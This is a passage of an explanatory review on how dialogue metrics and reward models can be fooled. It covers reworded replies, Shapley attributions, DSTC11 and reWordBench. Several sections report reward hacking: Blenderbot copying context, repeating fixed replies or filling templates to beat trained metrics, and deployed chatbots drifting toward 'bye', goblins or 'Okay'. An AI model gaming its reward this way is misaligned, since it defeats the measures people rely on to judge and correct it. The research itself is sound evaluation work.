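Suppose a metric's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and an altered reply scores 0.47 where the original scored 0.50. With 100 conversations, *δ* is 0.04 and the pair is a tie. With 400, *δ* is 0.02 and the pair counts as a fall. The larger sample moves the same metric from failing to passing if the altered reply was a corruption, and from passing to failing if it was a natural paraphrase.

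A researcher could therefore lower the error rates for dullness or contradiction, and raise those for paraphrases, just by calculating the threshold from more conversations. With a very large sample, nearly any change in score would exceed the threshold, and a metric that gives scores to several decimal places would fail almost every paraphrase test. This makes Pang-C's 0.87 on natural paraphrases hard to interpret, because the scores may have changed a lot or only by slightly more than a low threshold.

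A better threshold would be based on edits that people judge harmless. If 95% of these edits change a metric's score by less than 0.06, a fall of 0.03 is within the metric's normal variation, however many conversations the researcher tests.

### What each word adds to the score

To find out why DialogRPT made mistakes, Khalid and Lee estimated how much each word contributed to its scores on DailyDialog. They used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The method hides some of a reply's words, restores one and records how much the score changes. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be restored.

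The reply "Sounds good" might score 0.5 in full, 0.3 with only "Sounds" visible, and 0.2 with only "good" visible or with both words hidden. Revealing "Sounds" adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.3 if second, so its value is the average, 0.2. Revealing "good" adds nothing if it is revealed first and 0.2 if second, so its value is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between the scores of the full reply and the hidden one.

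A reply of 20 words has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words. Khalid and Lee therefore used an approximation, scoring only some of the combinations and fitting a linear formula to the scores. They replaced each hidden word with the model's "masking token", a symbol that stands for a missing word. GPT-2, which DialogRPT builds on, has no such symbol, and they don't say what they used instead. Any substitute that was rare in the training data could distort the scores.

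Khalid and Lee's main example is a witness to a bank robbery who has described a man coming in with a gun. In the corrupted reply, the witness says, "I did not see a man come in with a gun." The words "did not see" got higher values than most of the other words. They take this as proof that DialogRPT doesn't account for how a negated verb can contradict the context.

A strong reaction to "not" doesn't prove that a metric misunderstood the contradiction, because a metric that understood it perfectly would also react strongly, giving the word a large *negative* value. Khalid and Lee rescaled the values using the smallest and the largest, so their charts don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. Even a positive value might not mean the metric misunderstood, since hiding "did not see" also removes the sentence's main verb.

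A more direct check would be to score "I saw a man come in with a gun" in the same place. This is also a poor answer to the question about the man's face, but it doesn't contradict anything. If DialogRPT scored the negated sentence the same or higher, that would be evidence that it misses the contradiction.

Khalid and Lee also added up the Shapley values for each reply and found that, for nearly every corruption, the damaged material had at least as much total importance as the original. This is weaker evidence of DialogRPT's faults than the error rates are. A reply's Shapley values sum to its score minus the score with everything hidden, so when the program replaces the whole reply, comparing the totals is close to comparing the scores again. When the program adds words, as in repetition, the total can grow because there are more words to count.

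### Separate metrics for separate faults

Khalid and Lee suggest that a series of metrics, each for one aspect of conversation, might judge overall quality better than a single metric. Human ratings give this some support. Pang and colleagues had five people rate 50 dialogues for coherence, fluency, diversity and consistency. The ratings for fluency and coherence had a correlation of 0.42, and those for every other pair had a correlation below 0.1. With only 50 dialogues, a real correlation of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed, but the four qualities are clearly not all the same.

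Adding Pang-C to DialogRPT would help with repetition and copied answers, but neither metric is reliable on dull replies or wrong names, so the combination would probably miss many of those too. A metric built for one quality also isn't necessarily good at measuring it. Pang-L was designed to detect contradictions, but on DailyDialog it did no better at this than Pang-C. It was more consistent across datasets, with error rates of 0.29 on Reddit and 0.33 on PersonaChat, while Pang-C's error rate rose to around 0.5.

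A single overall score also depends on how the separate scores are combined. If a reply gets 0.9 for fluency, 0.9 for interest and 0.1 for consistency, the average is still 0.63, but the product is only 0.08. DialogRPT takes a weighted sum of the scores from its three networks for votes and replies, then multiplies it by a score for how human the reply seems. The result matched people's choice between two chatbot replies 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the weighted sum alone.

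Later work has also found that different metrics catch different faults. In Vasselli and Watanabe's *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, GPT-4 handled generic replies and repeated context well, but UniEval, a trained metric that correlates less with human ratings, was better at marking down ungrammatical replies. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) found that a simple combination of metrics gave low ranks to grammar-correction systems built to fool the individual metrics. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) used UniEval, GPT-4 and a third metric to score separate qualities of dialogue. It found them generally reliable for this, but warns that a reply with a high score on any of them may still not make complete sense.

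## Training a chatbot to find the replies a metric overrates

Khalid and Lee's suite can only expose faults that somebody thought of in advance. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues instead trained a chatbot to find replies that a metric overrates. They used the metric's score as the reward, which should improve the chatbot's replies if the metric is sound. But the chatbot learned to copy the conversation, give everyone the same answer or fill in a template, and these replies usually scored higher than replies written by people.

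### How the search works

The chatbot was Blenderbot, a leading system at the time. It reads a context and writes a reply, and the metric scores the reply. A second network estimates what score to expect. If the reply did better than expected, the training program makes that reply more likely in future, and if it did worse, less likely. Then the loop starts again with another context. This is reinforcement learning, and each update has the form:

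change in the chatbot ∝ *A*(*c*, *r*) ∇ log *π*(*r* | *c*)

Here *π*(*r* | *c*) is the probability that the chatbot gives reply *r* in context *c*, and ∇ log *π* is the adjustment that raises this probability fastest. The advantage, *A*, is roughly the reply's score minus the expected score. Training uses no other information about quality, so it does not discourage terrible replies that score well.

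Deriu and colleagues tested six scores from four families of reference-free metrics. Three of the scores belong to USR, which Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, designed to measure several qualities of a reply:

- USR-MLM hides the words of the reply one at a time and has a language model estimate how probable each one is, given the context and the rest of the reply.
- USR-Ret is a network that learned to tell the real reply from a random negative.
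- USR-Full combines the two, with weights fitted to human ratings.

*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MAUDE, which also learned from random negatives, as well as from replies whose words its designers had shuffled, deleted or repeated. ATT (Gao and colleagues, 2021) estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. The sixth score is the probability that Blender's language model assigns to the reply.

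For each score, Deriu and colleagues trained Blenderbot separately on DailyDialog, PersonaChat and Empathetic Dialogues (conversations about emotional experiences). Each run had 15 rounds of 500 updates. They did ten runs for each of the 18 combinations of score and dataset, and kept the highest-scoring run from each ten. Keeping only the top run makes sense when looking for a metric's worst weakness, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would find that weakness.

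### Copying, fixed replies and templates

Blenderbot learned to copy earlier turns of the conversation in three of the 18 combinations, all with USR. In a PersonaChat conversation about a crowded home, its reply ran earlier turns together into "i've always wanted to move 25 people and 3 toilets that would be awful" and then kept copying. USR-Full scored this reply 8.50, above the 7.51 average for human replies in that dataset.

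Thirteen combinations each led to a single reply used whatever the context, which Deriu and colleagues call a fixed response. For MAUDE on DailyDialog, it was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" Blenderbot gave this answer to someone discussing a meeting with a superior, and MAUDE scored it 0.99 out of 1. For USR-MLM on PersonaChat, Blenderbot claimed to be a stay-at-home mother trying to work out what to do with her life. Most of the fixed responses are ordinary English, but those for ATT on DailyDialog and PersonaChat are strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words.

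In the other two combinations, both with USR-Full, Blenderbot learned a template. On DailyDialog, it was "i'm not sure if i'd like to …", completed with words from the context and followed by "i'll let you know if i do". On Empathetic Dialogues, someone said that a presentation had gone well and that being prepared had given them confidence. Blenderbot generated "i don't think i gained confidence by being so prepared", along with an expression of sympathy and a question about what they meant. This reply scored 9.07 on USR-Full.

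The label "fixed response" fits some cases better than others. For MAUDE on DailyDialog, 99% of Blenderbot's replies were identical, but the most common reply made up only 1% of the total for the Blender score on PersonaChat.

### Did these replies beat people?

Each cell in the table gives the average scores for human replies, the strategy Blenderbot learned, and plain copying of the context, in that order. Deriu and colleagues tested copying separately on every metric. For the learned strategies, they scored a simplified version, such as the single most common sentence.

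| Score | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR-Ret | 0.928 / 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.891 / 0.994 / 0.996 | 0.927 / 0.977 / 0.925 |
| USR-MLM | 0.409 / 0.505 / 0.811 | 0.384 / 0.912 / 0.885 | 0.267 / 0.852 / 0.794 |
| USR-Full | 7.904 / 7.091 / 9.429 | 7.611 / 7.240 / 9.617 | 7.512 / 7.542 / 8.933 |
| ATT | 0.0006 / 0.435 / 0.0002 | 0.120 / 0.731 / 0.054 | 0.0024 / 0.813 / 0.0001 |
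| MAUDE | 0.898 / 0.985 / 0.921 | 0.942 / 0.976 / 0.935 | 0.951 / 0.933 / 0.898 |
| Blender | 0.183 / 0.239 / 0.233 | 0.264 / 0.333 / 0.358 | 0.153 / 0.250 / 0.223 |

The learned strategy scored higher than people in 15 of the 18 pairings of metric and dataset. People scored higher on USR-Full in DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, and on MAUDE in PersonaChat. Deriu and colleagues also write that copying beat people by a significant margin on USR-Full in PersonaChat, but they report no significance test. Plain copying scored 8.933 there, clearly above the 7.512 for people, but the learned version scored only 7.542.

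USR-Full seemed more resistant to the learned strategies than the other scores, but plain copying scored at least 1.4 points higher on it than human replies did in every dataset. Blenderbot had not found the most effective strategy, likely because, according to the paper, the chatbot stops exploring. In one run, the share of identical replies rose from 0 to 94% while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. A chatbot that nearly always gives the same reply rarely tries anything better, so a low score from this kind of search is weak evidence that a metric is hard to exploit.

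The simplified strategies also understate how well Blenderbot scored. Its own replies scored higher than the human replies in 17 of the 18 combinations. For example, they averaged 0.98 on MAUDE in PersonaChat, compared with 0.951 for the human replies, and 8.67 on USR-Full in Empathetic Dialogues, compared with 7.611.

The gap on ATT in DailyDialog is more than 700-fold, 0.435 against 0.0006, mostly because human replies there score close to zero. ATT was trained on Reddit, and its scores had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.15 on DailyDialog and −0.10 on PersonaChat. The result on Empathetic Dialogues is more informative because the correlation there was higher, at 0.39, yet ATT still scored a misspelt outburst of shame at 0.731 and human replies at 0.120.

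The scores for human replies on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues are also in doubt, because a chatbot called BERT-Rank has exactly the same averages as people on five of the six scores. BERT-Rank may have picked the human replies from a list of candidates, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. PersonaChat doesn't have this problem, and there the fixed reply for USR-MLM scored 0.852, compared with 0.267 for people.

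A metric could correlate well with human ratings and still overrate bad replies. USR-Ret's correlations were between 0.52 and 0.61, among the highest of the six metrics, yet it gave copied text a nearly perfect score on two datasets. The correlations were measured on replies from humans and ordinary chatbots, which seldom copy whole turns.

### Why these replies score well

USR-MLM probably rewards copying because it hides words only in the reply. If the reply repeats the context, the hidden word still appears in the context, so the language model can easily predict it. USR-Ret probably favours copied text for the same reason as DialogRPT, since both learned to reject random replies.

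Mehri and Eskenazi expected USR-Ret to score generic replies at about 0.5, because these replies appear in training both as real replies and as random negatives. But on PersonaChat, USR-Ret gave an average score of 0.977 to a reply that begins "I love to be a musician. I love music." and asks what music the other person likes. This reply is too odd to have appeared often in either role, so the result doesn't refute their reasoning. It does show that USR-Ret can give a high relevance score to a reply that ignores the conversation.

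MAUDE seems to give higher scores to questions. Sinha and colleagues found that its average score for a conversation had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of how inquisitive the chatbot was, but −0.04 with ratings of how well it avoided repetition. Two of the three fixed replies for MAUDE end in a question. The third is a wish to be a child again, which a preference for questions doesn't explain.

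ATT is the only metric that resisted copying on all three datasets. In its designers' test, it ranked the human reply above a copied turn 96.7% of the time. Blenderbot still found new nonsense that ATT accepted. This failure is the most surprising, because Gao and colleagues had trained ATT in much the same way. They rewarded a chatbot for replies that ATT wrongly rated highly, trained ATT to reject those replies, then reset the chatbot and repeated the process, keeping the bad replies from every earlier round. Because the chatbot tended to find one pattern that worked in most contexts, they added a second network to penalise replies that ignored the context. After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy stayed above 75% against every earlier attack. Blenderbot may have succeeded because it started with a different style or because the conversations were not from Reddit.

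### What a search finds and what it misses

A fixed list of corruptions tests whether a metric recognises known faults. MAUDE does well on such a list, partly because it was trained on one. When Sinha and colleagues repeated words in a good reply, MAUDE's score for it fell by an average of 0.87, and when they shuffled the words, it fell by 0.73. Neither test would have uncovered the question about the car. The search can find such a reply because it combines words freely and gets feedback from the metric at every step.

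A person can sometimes find a reply that a simple metric overrates by hand. Mehri and Eskenazi used F-1, a word-overlap metric, to score a meaningless string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in Topical-Chat. It got 25.6, 3.6 points more than a trained chatbot. Such replies are harder to guess when the metric is neural. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports that translation programs trained to raise their scores on BLEURT or BARTScore, two metrics for machine translation, produced nearly the same sentences whatever the source text was. For BARTScore, these sentences were just simple words repeated.

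LLM evaluators can have this weakness too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same irrelevant reply to every request can get top-ranked results from them.

Reinforcement learning finds replies that a metric scores too highly, but it is poor at finding subtle factual errors. Suppose that a metric gives the same score to "Priya has a spare seat" and "Marcus has a spare seat", although Priya is the driver. This is a serious fault, but training doesn't push the chatbot towards the mistake, because saying "Marcus" doesn't raise the score. Even if a contradiction did raise the score, training would tend to favour copying the context, which raises it more. A tester therefore needs a fixed list of tests for wrong names and contradictions. The list can also include tricks that a search has found, such as copying.

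Deriu and colleagues' loop is also harsher than normal training because it doesn't penalize the chatbot for drifting away from ordinary speech. Developers usually add such a penalty, along with other rewards.

### Chatbots that drift towards stock phrases

Sinha and colleagues had suggested using MAUDE to train better chatbots. Developers now often train chatbots on learned scores like MAUDE's, especially when no program can check whether an answer is right. They call the metric a reward model. Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe chatbots that developed repetitive habits during this kind of training, though the habits were usually milder than Blenderbot's.

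In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart. The model looked very reliable, because its average score over ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. They then trained the chatbot on this score together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a penalty for drifting from its starting point. In a live test of the version with the most weight on hearts, users gave 28% more of them. But the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and when a user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly.

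Blenderbot's tricks raised a metric's score for replies that people would dislike. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, did get more hearts from users, so part of the fault was in choosing hearts as the goal. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. This version of the chatbot also scored 16% lower on average for helpfulness.

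*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* used an LLM evaluator's scores as the reward for training chatbots on DailyDialog. The evaluator, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, compared each reply with what the person had said. Its scores rose throughout training, but the trained chatbots never won a comparison with the human reply, whereas the original chatbot had won about 36% of them. The trained chatbots had learned to write long, overly agreeable replies, repeat recent turns word for word and put several possible answers in brackets. Filtering out some of these tricks and rewarding a suitable length led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger evaluator may be harder to exploit, but nobody in the study trained a chatbot against it.

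Such habits can also reach released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, probably partly because OpenAI reused ChatGPT's own answers as training data.

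A single mention of a goblin or question about hobbies is harmless. The fault appears only over many conversations, so a metric that scores each reply separately cannot detect it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the reward model more of the conversation would help. They first trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a second experiment, the chatbot wrote up to four replies in each conversation, so the reward model had access to the earlier ones, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

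They also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to its 30,000 training examples. The chatbot then learned mostly different habits that the repaired model overrated. The model's accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly unchanged (78.6%, against 78.5% before), so test accuracy did not reflect either the old weaknesses or the new ones.

What worked better was to keep looking for bad habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of replies and describes any habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks later replies for these habits, and each one found costs the chatbot half a point:

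*reward* = *reward model's score* − 0.5 × *number of penalised habits*

With these penalties, the counselling chatbot finished with a benchmark score of 3.80. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured this version, but another judge, Kimi K3, also scored it higher (4.06 against 3.54). The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without penalties, until the language model wrote a penalty that covered them.

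## Replies reworded with the meaning kept: DSTC11 and reWordBench

Most of the tests so far damage a reply and require its score to fall. In their 2022 workshop report, Mehri and colleagues also asked that metrics give a reply about the same score in the same context after it has been paraphrased, or translated into another language and back. Otherwise a chatbot could gain or lose points for wording that makes no difference to the user.

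In 2023 the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11), a competition for dialogue researchers, included a task on making metrics robust to rewording. An entry built mainly on ChatGPT won the part of the task on scoring single replies. But the task measured how well scores for reworded replies correlated with human ratings, and that correlation can stay the same even when rewording changes many of the individual scores.

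### How DSTC11 reworded the replies

The organisers, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, describe two ways to reword sentences. In back-translation, a program translates an English sentence into another language and back into English. The other method used Parrot, a paraphrasing model, to write several new versions of each sentence. The organisers preferred Parrot's paraphrases because translation programs had become so good that a sentence often came back almost or exactly the same.

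The DSTC11 organizers left the filtering to the entrants. Each rewording came with its edit distance from the original (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace), the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings, and a quality estimate from a program built to check translations. Entrants could use these figures to discard versions that had changed too little or too much.

The test set had 2,105 single turns and 59 whole dialogues, mostly from students' conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. The overview describes the rewordings as manual but doesn't explain how people made or checked them. People had rated the original replies for appropriateness, content richness, grammatical correctness and relevance. For each quality, the organisers calculated the Spearman correlation between these ratings and each metric's scores for the reworded replies, then averaged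 the four correlations. In the call for participation in DSTC11's Track 4, they had also promised to compare each metric's scores for the originals with its scores for the rewordings, but the final ranking used only the correlations.

The organisers' baseline, AM-FM, averages two numbers: the similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the previous turn, and the probability that a version of GPT-2 assigns to the reply in its context. The table shows the best result from each team.

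| Entry | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Team 4 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Team 6 | 0.42 | – |
| Team 7 | 0.38 | – |
| Baseline | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Team 3 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Team 1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The baseline's win on whole dialogues is doubtful. With 59 dialogues, a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way. DSTC11 also had a multilingual task, whose English test set contained the same 59 dialogues before paraphrasing, plus 40 translated from Chinese. On that set, the baseline's correlation was only 0.24, while Team 4's was 0.53. Paraphrasing is unlikely to have doubled the baseline's correlation, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of dialogues.

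### ChatGPT and the metrics trained on paraphrases

Team 4 (Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) described its entry in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*. The team asked ChatGPT to rate a reply from 1 to 5 for one quality and to return only the score. These ratings had a correlation of 0.44 on single replies. Combining ChatGPT's ratings for several qualities, with weights learned from other data, raised it to 0.48, and adding the team's own trained metrics raised it to 0.49. Without ChatGPT, the trained metrics reached only 0.33, slightly below the baseline. The team had worked on those metrics for months and on the prompts for about a day.

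They had also tried to make the trained metrics robust to paraphrase. They trained one network on each original reply together with a paraphrase, teaching it to recognise suitable replies while pushing its internal vectors for the two close together. They picked the paraphrases least similar to the originals, which worked better than using the most similar ones.

Mendonça and colleagues report Spearman correlations on the development data for original and paraphrased replies side by side, which makes the effect of rewording easier to see than in the final ranking. The word-order metric was trained to reject replies with shuffled, missing or repeated words, the relevance metric to reject randomly chosen replies, and the engagement metric was trained on Reddit posts.

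| Metric | Training text | Originals | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | original | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Word order | paraphrased | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Relevance | original | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | paraphrased | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Engagement | original | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Engagement | paraphrased | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected the relevance metric but removed most of the word-order metric's correlation with human ratings, and training on paraphrases didn't restore it. The test may be at fault rather than the metric. If a chatbot writes a garbled sentence, people rate its grammar low, but a paraphrasing model may then correct it. A sound metric should score the paraphrase higher, but the test still compares that score with the rating of the original.

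In *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2023), Team 6 also did best with ChatGPT. The team searched a store of rated dialogues for examples similar to the one being rated and put them in the prompt, which gave a correlation of 0.42. A small network trained on a language model's internal vectors reached 0.17. Open models prompted with two fixed examples reached 0.08, partly because they often continued the conversation instead of rating it, and the team then had to fill in a rating of 3.

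### What a steady correlation can hide

A metric can score paraphrases differently from the original replies and still correlate equally well with human ratings. Suppose people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A metric gives the originals 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and their paraphrases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Four of the five scores change by one point, but the Spearman correlation with the human ratings is 0.9 both times. A metric that took two points off every paraphrase would also keep its correlation, but it would be unfair to any chatbot whose style resembled the paraphrases.

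The mixture of chatbots in the DSTC11 test set makes the problem worse. Plátek and colleagues' best entry had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings of appropriateness over the whole set, but only 0.12 among ChatGPT's replies and 0.09 among GPT-3's. The metric was therefore much better at telling chatbots apart than at judging replies from the same one. Paraphrasing preserves many of the differences between chatbots, such as length. The ChatGPT conversations averaged 91 words per turn, compared with 17 for BlenderBot 3. A metric that mostly rewarded length could keep much of its correlation after Parrot had paraphrased every reply, even if its scores for individual replies changed a lot.

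Newer tests check scores item by item. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a goal described in words. It gives the model several phrasings of the same goal and counts how often the same attempt gets a failing score under one phrasing and a successful score under another. It measures accuracy separately by comparing the average score across the phrasings with a human score. A dialogue test could do the same with several paraphrases of each reply.

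### reWordBench

A reward model's bias toward certain wordings can spread to the chatbot it helps to train. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on reworded versions of RewardBench, a collection in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. A reward model ranks a pair correctly if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The strongest models had reached 95% or more on the original collection.

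One prompt asks for two species of ocean animals. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one names three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins). The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea. Its better answer is "Shark and dolphin", and its worse one is a longer sentence about the variety of creatures in the ocean. The better answer should still rank higher.

Paraphrasing is only one of 28 changes in the benchmark, which fall into three groups:

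- Fixed templates add material that should not matter, such as ten quotation marks on each side, a made-up web address or the phrase "and true is true" five times over. In one version, the better answer appears before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday variation and noise. They include paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, typing errors and the loss of a random word.
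- Changes for particular subjects include renaming the variables in a program, putting "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one, and swapping the layouts of two answers to a maths problem.

Accuracy fell for all ten models, often to below 50% on the more adversarial changes. In RewardBench's maths problems, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping these layouts cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly relied on the layout to choose the right answer. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

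Wu and colleagues tested rankings because few changes leave a reply exactly as good as before. Quotation marks around an answer don't alter its meaning, but they look odd, so a slightly lower score would be reasonable. If both answers get them, the better one should still score higher. But a ranking can stay correct despite large changes in score. If a pair's scores go from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3, the ranking is still correct, but the better answer has lost more than half its score. Wu and colleagues found that some changes altered the scores drastically while barely affecting ranking accuracy.

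A fall in accuracy also understates how many rankings change. If rewording makes ten correct rankings wrong and eight wrong rankings correct, 18 rankings have changed, but the number of correct rankings falls by only two.

### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt *x*, a reply *y* with human score *s*, and a paraphrase *y*′, the training minimises the average of:

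(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y*′))²

*R* is the model's score. The first term penalises distance from the human score, and the second penalises any gap between the scores of the reply and its paraphrase. The constant *α*, usually 10, weights the second term. For comparison, they trained a standard model on the first term alone, and a second that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same human score. The table leaves out this last model, whose overall drops were between those of the other two.

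| Subject | Model | Original text | All rewordings | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | equal scores | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Harder chat | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Harder chat | equal scores | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety | equal scores | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
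| Reasoning | standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | equal scores | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Surprisingly, training on paraphrases helped with changes that look nothing like paraphrases. On harder chat, it nearly halved the drop on other changes but barely affected the drop on paraphrases. On reasoning, the drop on paraphrases grew slightly.

But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model. On harder chat, the overall drop shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety, the drop shrank even though the new model was less accurate on both the original and the reworded text. Wu and colleagues treat accuracy on the reworded text as the better guide to quality, since the original collection has quirks, such as the boxed answers, that a model can exploit. By that standard, the training helped in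 three of the four subjects, by three to five points. They suggest that safety was the exception because the training data contained no examples specifically about it.

The training also improved the reward model's choice of answers. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. In the best case, the new model's selections won 59% of comparisons against the standard model's. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases for both the training and the test, so the new model may have benefited from sharing the judge's preferences.

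How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it copes with paraphrases. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds, built on the same language models and trained on the same data. An explicit reward model adds a last layer that turns the network's internal vector for the reply into a score. An implicit one uses the language model's own probabilities:

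*reward* = *β* log [*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here *P* is the probability of the reply after training, *P*₀ is its probability before training, and *β* is a constant. The explicit models generally ranked paraphrased and translated replies more accurately, although the implicit ones did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' dependence on exact wording. Training that makes one wording more probable may not change the probability of another with the same meaning, or may even lower it. This may partly explain why Pang-C, which also scores replies by their probability, failed far more of Khalid and Lee's natural paraphrases than DialogRPT did.

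### Paraphrases and ordinary inconsistency

An LLM evaluator can give the same text different scores if it scores it twice, so some of the change in score after a paraphrase is unrelated to the paraphrase. *JudgeSense* (2026), which rewords the evaluator's instructions rather than the reply, names this as a limitation of its own results. One remedy is to score some unchanged replies twice and compare the results.

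*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to four LLM evaluators: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The evaluators graded student essays from 1 to 6 and gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers in two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often they gave the expected score, averaged over the four. The layout column gives the range for three changes to spacing and indentation. The last column is for answers rewritten so that the verdict should flip.

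| Texts | Unchanged | Paraphrased | New layout | Verdict should flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 37.5% | 60.0% | 35.0–52.5% | – |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.0–61.7% | 63.3% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 57.5% | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0% |

The evaluators gave paraphrased essays the expected grade 60% of the time, but they did so even less often when the essay was unchanged, so most of the failures on paraphrased essays probably come from general unreliability on a six-point scale. Paraphrasing clearly made results worse only on FORTRESS. Dev and colleagues used only about ten samples for most tests, and their text and table disagree about which benchmark had the lowest paraphrase score, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the four models. None of the texts were casual conversation.

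### Whether a paraphrase is still as good a reply

All these tests assume that the new wording deserves the old score. The usual automatic check is to compare the embeddings of the two versions. Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for back-translation, conversion to speech and the removal of a word. This catches a version that has become nonsense or changed the subject, but it can miss a small change that matters. "I'd love to come" and "I'd hate to come" have the same subject and most of the same words, so their embeddings may well be close. Removing a random word can also reverse the meaning if that word is "not".

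Tone and implication are harder still. "I suppose I could come" and "I can come" both accept an invitation, but only the first sounds reluctant. Ben's "Yes please, Priya has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion" could become "You may attend, as a seat is available and your opinion would be useful." The information is the same, but the colder tone might make Lena wonder what she had done wrong. A lower score for this version would be correct, but the test would record it as an error.

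Human checks in these studies were light. Wu and colleagues judged their paraphrases reasonable after small manual checks, but note that the paraphrases aren't guaranteed to keep the original meaning. Dev and colleagues looked over the rewritten texts for the benchmarks in the table and accepted them all without edits. Neither group reports having people rate the original and the paraphrase separately for quality.

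The most useful check for dialogue would be to show each rater the context with only one of the two replies, original or reworded, so that they don't simply compare words. Raters could say how good the reply is, what it commits the speaker to and how the speaker seems to feel. If the answers match for both versions, a large change in a metric's score is an error. If people prefer one version, the metric should too. Raters need the context because "It is supposed to rain this week" is a hint in answer to a concert invitation but a plain forecast in answer to a question about the weather.

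Bad paraphrases do more harm in training than in testing. A test that includes them counts some justified score differences as errors, but a metric trained to give a reply and its paraphrase equal scores learns from them to ignore differences in tone or politeness.

### Metrics that pass by ignoring the wording

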